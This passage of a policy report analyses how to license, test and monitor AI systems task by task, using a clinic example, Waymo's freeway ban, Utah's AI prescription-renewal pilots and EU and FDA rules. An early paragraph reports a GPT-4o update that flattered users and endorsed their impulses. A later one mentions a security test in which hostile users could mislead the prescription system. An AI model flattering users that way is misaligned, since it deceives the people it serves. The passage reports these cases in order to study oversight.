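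OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4-mini System Card* provides a clearer case. The o3 model was much better than its predecessor, o1, at mathematics and coding. It also answered more questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures, scoring 59% against o1's 47%. But it made false claims on 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 was an improvement, but a deployer who had defined a false claim as a serious failure would have had to withdraw the certificate.

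Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 70.4% to 75.6%, while its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. That drop is about one problem in 30 and could easily be chance, which shows that a published benchmark can be a poor way to detect a small regression.

Developers can also miss a regression they have no test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the update had looked good in automated tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

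These cases show that better average performance is poor evidence about any one task, so the clinic has to compare versions separately for each task type. All of the models are obsolete, and the cases can't be used to estimate how often an update makes a model worse at a task.

### Monitoring by task type

Every month, the clinic should have a clinician grade a random sample of the system's replies within each task type, using the original test's definition of a serious failure. Complaints are also useful but can't replace the sample, because a patient who gets a plausible wrong dose has no reason to complain.

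Then it needs a rule for when to act. Comparing each month's failure rate with the limit doesn't work, since one failure in 20 cases is already 5%. Factories have used a better method since the 1950s, the cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running score. For a 1% limit, the clinic could use these rules:

- The score starts at 1 and never drops below 1.
- Each serious failure multiplies it by 5.
- Each acceptable reply multiplies it by 0.96.
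- The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

The multipliers compare a failure rate of 5% with the limit of 1%. A failure is five times as likely at the higher rate (5/1), and an acceptable reply is slightly less likely (95/99, or 0.96). One failure raises the score from 1 to 5, and a second within the next six cases raises it above 20. Because the score can't fall below 1, a long good record can't hide a recent decline.

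Suppose the clinic gets 1,000 messages a month and reviews 5% of the replies, chosen at random from all of them. Of those 50 replies, about one concerns kidney doses, and in roughly a third of months none does. Suppose also that the developer had fixed kidney dosing, the clinic had licensed the system for it, and an update then brought back the old failure rate of 20%. With 20 kidney-dosing messages a month, the system now makes four serious failures a month. The table gives the average wait for an alarm at this and other failure rates:

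| True serious-failure rate | Reviewed cases before the alarm | Wait if one case a month is reviewed | Wait if all 20 are reviewed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (a false alarm) | 1,130 | 94 years | 4.7 years |
| 2% | 280 | 23 years | 14 months |
| 5% | 63 | 5 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 11 | 11 months | 17 days |

If the clinic reviewed one kidney-dosing reply a month, the system would make about 45 serious failures before the alarm, compared with two or three if the clinic reviewed every such reply. Reviewing them all needn't take extra time, because the clinic can keep its total at 50 by reviewing 30 of the other 980 replies instead of 49.

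Even full review is slow to detect a small decline in performance on a rare task. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would take 14 months to find, and by then the developer would probably have changed the model again. The clinic should therefore keep its original test messages and run every new version on them, so that it doesn't have to wait for patients to write. This test won't detect changes in the patients or the staff, so the clinic needs the monthly sample as well. It should also replace some of the saved messages regularly, so that nobody ends up tuning the prompts to them.

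When the alarm sounds, the clinic can send that task type to staff while it investigates and leave the others running.

### Which changes reopen which certificates

Testing all five task types at the minimum size takes 1,495 cases and about 75 hours of a clinician's time, which is too much to repeat after every small change. The FDA has the same problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and this requirement works very badly for software that changes every few months.

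Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and the way the update reaches users.
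3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer is supposed to record the failure and leave the change out.

A clinic could write a similar plan before it licenses a system, with a list of the certificates that each change would reopen:

| Change | Certificates to reopen | What to test |
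|---|---|---|
| New model version | All five | The full saved test for each task type |
| New sentence in the shared prompt | All five | A short test of each task type |
| New link to the booking calendar | Appointments | Booking messages, including some with the link broken |
| New guideline on kidney doses | Kidney dosing, and any other drug task it affects | The saved messages, graded by the new guideline |
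| A nursing home joins the clinic | All five, for its residents | New messages from those residents |
| Nurses approve far more replies an hour | Every task type they supervise | Nurse and system together at the new pace |

For the short test, 59 cases without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. Testing all five types this way takes 295 cases and about 15 hours. The test would usually catch a collapse like the one in kidney dosing but would often miss a rise from 0.5% to 2%. It therefore suits only changes that the clinic has good reason to think are minor.

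The FDA's approach works best when the party that writes the plan also controls the changes. A device manufacturer can say that it will retrain its model on images from a new scanner. A clinic that rents a general-purpose model may learn only that the next version is "better", which is too vague to assess in advance. The clinic can still set the tests and pass marks beforehand. Its contract should let it stay on the old version long enough to run them. It could also have the new version draft replies to live messages without sending them.

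### How hospitals keep reviewing clinicians

Hospitals keep reviewing clinicians after granting them privileges. In 2007, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, introduced two kinds of review. A focused review examines a clinician's first cases under a new privilege, or looks into a concern about existing work. An ongoing review collects performance data on all clinicians with privileges at regular intervals, so that the hospital can notice a problem before the next renewal.

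A clinic could give every newly licensed task a focused review, as Utah's prescription pilot does when physicians check its early renewals, and then move to the monthly sample. Each new model version should also start with focused review, however good the previous version's record was.

Hospitals also have trouble monitoring rare work. *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality* (Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer, 2004) examined seven operations and found that most hospitals performed only one of them, coronary bypass surgery, often enough to detect a doubled death rate over three years. The problem is worse for ongoing reviews of individual surgeons, who each do fewer operations than a hospital. AI systems have an advantage because many clinics may use the same version and could pool their results. Fifty clinics of this size would have 1,000 kidney-dosing cases a month between them,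 though differences in their prompts and records would make the pooled figure less exact for any one clinic.

### California's order on driverless freeway travel

In November 2026, California withdrew part of the scope of an automated system belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and left the rest in place.

Until recently, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke an autonomous vehicle company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's driverless taxis blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. That October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, the department suspended all of the company's driverless permits and allowed it to test only with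 a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise never got its driverless permits back. Since 28 April 2026, the department has also been able to restrict a company's road types, area, hours or fleet size, or require a person in the car.

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, describes six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, and by 29 June it had updated the software on every affected car to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that passenger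 trips on freeways returned gradually from late July.

The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. City driving continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

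Waymo's safety record is very good on average. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers.

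These figures provide almost no evidence about freeway construction zones. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles to be statistically useful. It also counts only crashes, so it doesn't include cases where a car drives past road workers without hitting anyone. Even on surface streets, the advantage varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it, regardless of who was at fault. The figures also combine many software versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the accumulated miles.

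The DMV barred the cars from whole freeways, although the cited incidents involved only construction zones and a police traffic break. This makes sense because the cars were failing to recognise some of the closures, so they could not have reliably obeyed a rule against entering construction zones. A freeway ban is easier to follow because a map shows which roads are freeways.

Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles by 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. A separate recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had corrected with a software update before filing.

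California will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. In its public statement, the department doesn't say how much evidence that will take. Waymo would need to handle 299 freeway closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than 1% of them. It should count closures rather than cars, because three cars with the same software that make the same mistake at the same closure provide little more evidence than one.

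## Limited licences already granted to AI systems

California removed freeways from a broad permit, while Utah began with a narrow one that lets an AI system do a single task in a doctor's job. In October 2025, the state agreed that software from Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and arranges video visits with doctors, could renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The signatures on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* date from 23 and 24 October, though some accounts put the start in January 2026, when the Utah Department of Commerce made the agreement public in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

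### What Utah allowed

In Utah, Doctronic's software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192 medicines. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. For 12 months, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The state denies that this is an endorsement or a licence, but the arrangement permits specified work, under conditions and for a limited time.

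A patient who wants a renewal opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software compares the photograph with records in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy; otherwise, a doctor takes over. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

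Doctors check less of the work as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, which would be a much weaker check than the one in the signed agreement.

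### How much 250 cases can show

Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* and MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, both early reports, put the first number at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, while the signed agreement sets it at 250 patients altogether. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, once it has reached 250 and the Office approves.

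If doctors had found no serious failure in the first 250 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1.2% for renewals as a whole. But 250 cases across 192 medicines average only about 1.3 per medicine. To bring that bound down to 1% for each medicine separately, Doctronic would need 299 cases of each without a serious failure, or about 57,000 in total.

Patients also request some medicines far more often than others. A medicine that accounts for one request in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 requests. Under the original rule, the software could easily have moved to phase two before any doctor had seen it renew that medicine.

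The new rule is an improvement, but how much it helps depends on how the state groups the medicines. The agreement's list sorts them into nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If the state's groups follow those classes, phase one now requires 2,250 prescriptions, and a clean record would give each class its own upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. These bounds would be slightly less certain than if every renewal were independent, because a patient who renews three medicines in one sitting gives one account of her health, and all three renewals could fail for the same reason.

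These classes group medicines by use, which is a poor guide to how a renewal might go wrong. The 50 medicines under "Inflammation/Pain" include paracetamol, hay fever tablets, asthma inhalers and the steroid prednisone. In that class, 250 prescriptions would average five per medicine, and hay fever tablets could account for a large share of the 250. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, was in the same class as common cholesterol drugs until the state removed it.

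Grouping medicines makes sense when their renewals need the same checks and a missed check would do similar harm. Apixaban and rivaroxaban are a reasonable pair because both prevent blood clots, can cause serious bleeding and are partly cleared by the kidneys. Statins are harder to group because simvastatin and lovastatin interact with the blood pressure drugs diltiazem and verapamil, which are also on the list, while rosuvastatin and pravastatin mostly do not. A tester could put simvastatin and lovastatin in their own group, or include enough patients who take them with one of those blood pressure drugs. Twenty groups defined this way would need about 6,000 clean cases for a 1% limit on each, plus a few cases of every medicine to catch any that differ from the rest of their group.

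In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a common set of questions about bleeding for patients renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, with a doctor taking over after any worrying answer. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file. The memorandum would bar the software from renewing short courses of steroids and require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

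### Results so far

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2%. These results are good, but they come from a different task than the pilot's. Deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days takes different information from diagnosing a new sore throat.

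In May, Utah published results from the first five months, summarised in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They found 69% of the handovers appropriate and the other 31% too cautious. In 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 recommended renewals for which a doctor wanted more information and 87 handovers that a doctor thought unnecessary.

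A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agreement rate rises from 91% to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor accepted it. This is a generous way to count, because nobody asked a second doctor to look for problems in the 91% that the first had accepted, so the second review could only raise the rate.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease and the software didn't ask about it, the reviewer would see no problem in the record and approve the renewal. The review therefore tests the software's decisions reasonably well but tests its interviewing poorly, and interviewing is where the chatbots lost so much accuracy in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. Someone could test the interviewing by having a doctor call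 a random sample of patients, or by comparing the answers patients gave the software with their full medical records.

Disagreement between doctors makes the results even harder to interpret. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good sign, but if doctors disagree about several renewals in every 100, their rate of agreement with the software can't show whether it fails seriously on fewer than one in 100.

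Ratings of harm would come closer to answering that question, and the state has some. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases of disagreement on a published scale, none of them worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". However, both the ratings and the reviewing doctors were the company's own. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

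The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it contained 200 recommended renewals, 3% would be six that neither doctor accepted, and the upper bound on that rate would be 5.8%, so a few months of a small pilot can rule out little. This isn't an estimate of serious failures, because most of those six might be harmless requests for a newer blood test.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, using the handovers that doctors found too cautious. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait. It would also change the system that the doctors had reviewed, and the newly approved cases would be ones it had previously handed over as doubtful. The signed agreement names no model version and doesn't restart the count after an update. In a data sheet cited by TechTarget, the state said it was in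 no hurry to make the system less cautious.

An outside security test found possible weaknesses when someone tries to mislead the system. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users, and that fixed rules prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Its distinction between typical and hostile users is reasonable, but it means that the doctors' reviews and the security test can't replace each other. A clean record with 250 honest patients would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles a patient who lies to get a drug.

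### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Like Public Citizen, they argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement. They warned that a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years if nobody reassessed the drug's dose, side effects and effectiveness.

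The state refused the next day. Two officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a doctor still approved every renewal in phase one. They added that the software asks about the things the board had listed. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

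The reply is a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't settle the board's main objection, about what happens when doctors stop approving renewals in advance. Phase one could settle part of that objection if the reviewers had enough information to notice an outdated treatment.

Access to medical records is therefore the most important practical question in the dispute. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not her kidney function or why a specialist stopped a drug last month. In its May memorandum, the state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full record or arrange a free video visit with a doctor. It chose a weaker rule, under which the software recommends both and records the patient's reason if she declines.

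The state defends the weaker rule by arguing that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter one. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on dispensing records. A strict rule could also shut out the patients who need the service most, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the memorandum concedes that past results matter most in long-term disease, and that an emergency doctor, unlike a chatbot, can examine the patient.

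The state also argued that the full record would add little because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because metformin is on the list and the same memorandum gives it as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter. Utah could therefore have the same problem as the clinic, where a kidney-dosing case looks like an ordinary renewal. The same hard stop for missing or old kidney results would deal with it with little inconvenience.

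### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes as the accountable practitioner behind the order. The agreement weakens this accountability, because the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor who relies on the software and only serves as the named prescriber, with no direct contact with the patient. This work therefore puts the doctor's licence at little risk.

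Patients keep their right to sue. At first, Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed striking out the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello points out that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has brought such a case.

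### Utah's later pilots

By October 2026, Utah had authorised four more companies. Legion Health and August AI renew existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams for it, so its patients can get a first prescription from an AI system. Expect Fitness offers assessments and exercises for physical therapy.

The later agreements have clearer standards than Doctronic's, which names the rates to measure without setting any targets:

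| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common medicines | Renewing psychiatric maintenance medicines | Diagnosing and treating mild acne |
| First stage | A doctor approves every renewal | A doctor approves the first 250 renewals | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| Standard for moving on | No figure in the signed agreement | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
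| Next stage | Doctors review 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Doctors review 1,000 requests afterwards, with more than 99% agreement required | Doctors review prescriptions weekly |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says Legion's limits allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If every disagreement were a real error, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 3.6% and 1.6%. Doctronic's early results would have failed the 98% standard at either 91% or 97%. The comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic covers far more kinds of medicine, but that is also a reason to license a narrower group first. Legion's software must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, and it may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

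The acne pilot shows how a state can allow a harder task by limiting which drugs and patients it covers. The software may prescribe only mild topical treatments, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It must block or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. A lower agreement rate is defensible because a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug. But the strength of the evidence from meeting the standard of no missed hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If 15 of 300 patients should have been stopped, catching all 15 would still be compatible with missing up to 18% of such patients.

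Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a state approves one use of AI and soon finds it has allowed much more. Utah's programme grew from one company to five in about a year, and officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate around 40 more proposals. This needn't be a problem if there is separate evidence for each new task, as the acne pilot is meant to provide. The danger is greater when a company widens an existing licence. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs after its system has proved safe, but good results with tablets wouldn't show that the system can handle injectables.

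Doctronic's pilot is less advanced than its marketing suggests. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, which now lists 190 medicines, advertises authority to renew prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. Under the agreement, that authority begins only in phase two, and the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. Its first 12 months ended in October 2026. The state treats any continuation as a new decision, and its published answers mention neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

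### An AI law firm for small debts

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software writes reminders and formal demands, prepares the court claim and guides the client through the small claims process.

The SRA licensed a firm; it didn't certify a model or assess demand letters and court forms separately. The narrow scope comes mainly from the firm's choice of work and from safeguards the SRA discussed with its owners before authorising it. The safeguard most relevant to uneven competence bars the software from proposing case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. This removes a known weak task and leaves the rest of the role in place, much as the clinic would exclude kidney dosing.

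According to the SRA's announcement, the regulator examined the firm's processes for checking the quality of its work, protecting confidential information, avoiding conflicts of interest and controlling the risk of invented facts. The announcement gave no failure rate, test size or pass mark, so outsiders could not work out an upper bound on the failure rate for any task. The founders planned to check every output at first and only a sample later, which resembles Utah's phases but without published numbers.

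Accountability is much simpler than in Utah. Named solicitors answer to the SRA for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry the same professional insurance as any other firm. The client must also approve each step before the software takes it. This is a weak check on legal errors, since people who could spot them would have less need of the service. It also doesn't protect the person on the other side of the claim. But the sums are small, a court decides disputed claims, and a mistaken demand for £800 is easier to put right than a mistaken dose. It was therefore reasonable for the SRA to ask for less evidence than a medical regulator should.

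### Product rules based on intended use

Regulators approve most of the AI now in hospitals one product at a time, each for a stated use. Under US law, software can become a medical device because of how its maker intends it to be used, which regulators infer from labels, advertising and other statements. The FDA then judges the device for that use. On the most common route, clearance, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market with the same intended use.

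In 2018, the FDA authorised an AI system called IDx-DR to look for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and only photographs from one model of camera. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, exceeding the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

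The system still missed about one case in eight, far more than the clinic's 1% limit would allow. Authorising it was sensible anyway, because many people with diabetes never get an eye examination, and those whom the system clears are supposed to come back for another test. The authorisation covered one task, tested in one trial, and the company has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as labelled.

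The EU's AI Act depends on a similar idea, the "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions. If that purpose counts as high-risk, as triage of emergency patients or selection of job applicants does, the provider must manage the risks, test the system, state its accuracy and allow for human oversight. For many of these uses the provider assesses itself, though medical software often needs an outside assessor as well under the EU's device rules. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

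General-purpose models fit poorly into both systems, because a model that can attempt almost anything has no single use to test. If a developer offers one as an assistant for everyday questions and warns users not to rely on it for medical advice, it has no stated medical purpose, even if thousands of people ask it about their medicines every day. If another company offers the same model as a "medication adviser", the software may count as a medical device, even though its answers haven't changed. The rules still apply to companies that make medical claims, but they give other companies a reason to describe their products vaguely.

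A stated purpose can also be too broad to protect anyone, as "answering patients' messages" would be under the Cicero bill. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to describe performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. This might reveal the clinic's trouble with kidney patients, but it is a weaker safeguard than a pass mark for each task.

The Utah pilot may also fall under federal law, which the state can't waive, because software that decides whether a patient should continue a drug looks a lot like a medical device. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That leaves Utah, whose AI office isn't a medical regulator, as the main official judge of whether the evidence is good enough.

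In Europe, a deployer may have to take on the developer's duties. If a clinic gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that isn't classed as high-risk, the AI Act treats the clinic as the provider. The clinic must then document and assess a system whose weights and training data it can't see. The developer of the underlying model must supply some technical information but doesn't have to test the model on the clinic's messages. This is partly fair, because the clinic chose the use and has the relevant records, but a small clinic would struggle to carry out these duties. EU countries must also have new product liability rules in force by 9 December 2026. These treat software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable to patients harmed by a defect even if nobody proves that it was careless.
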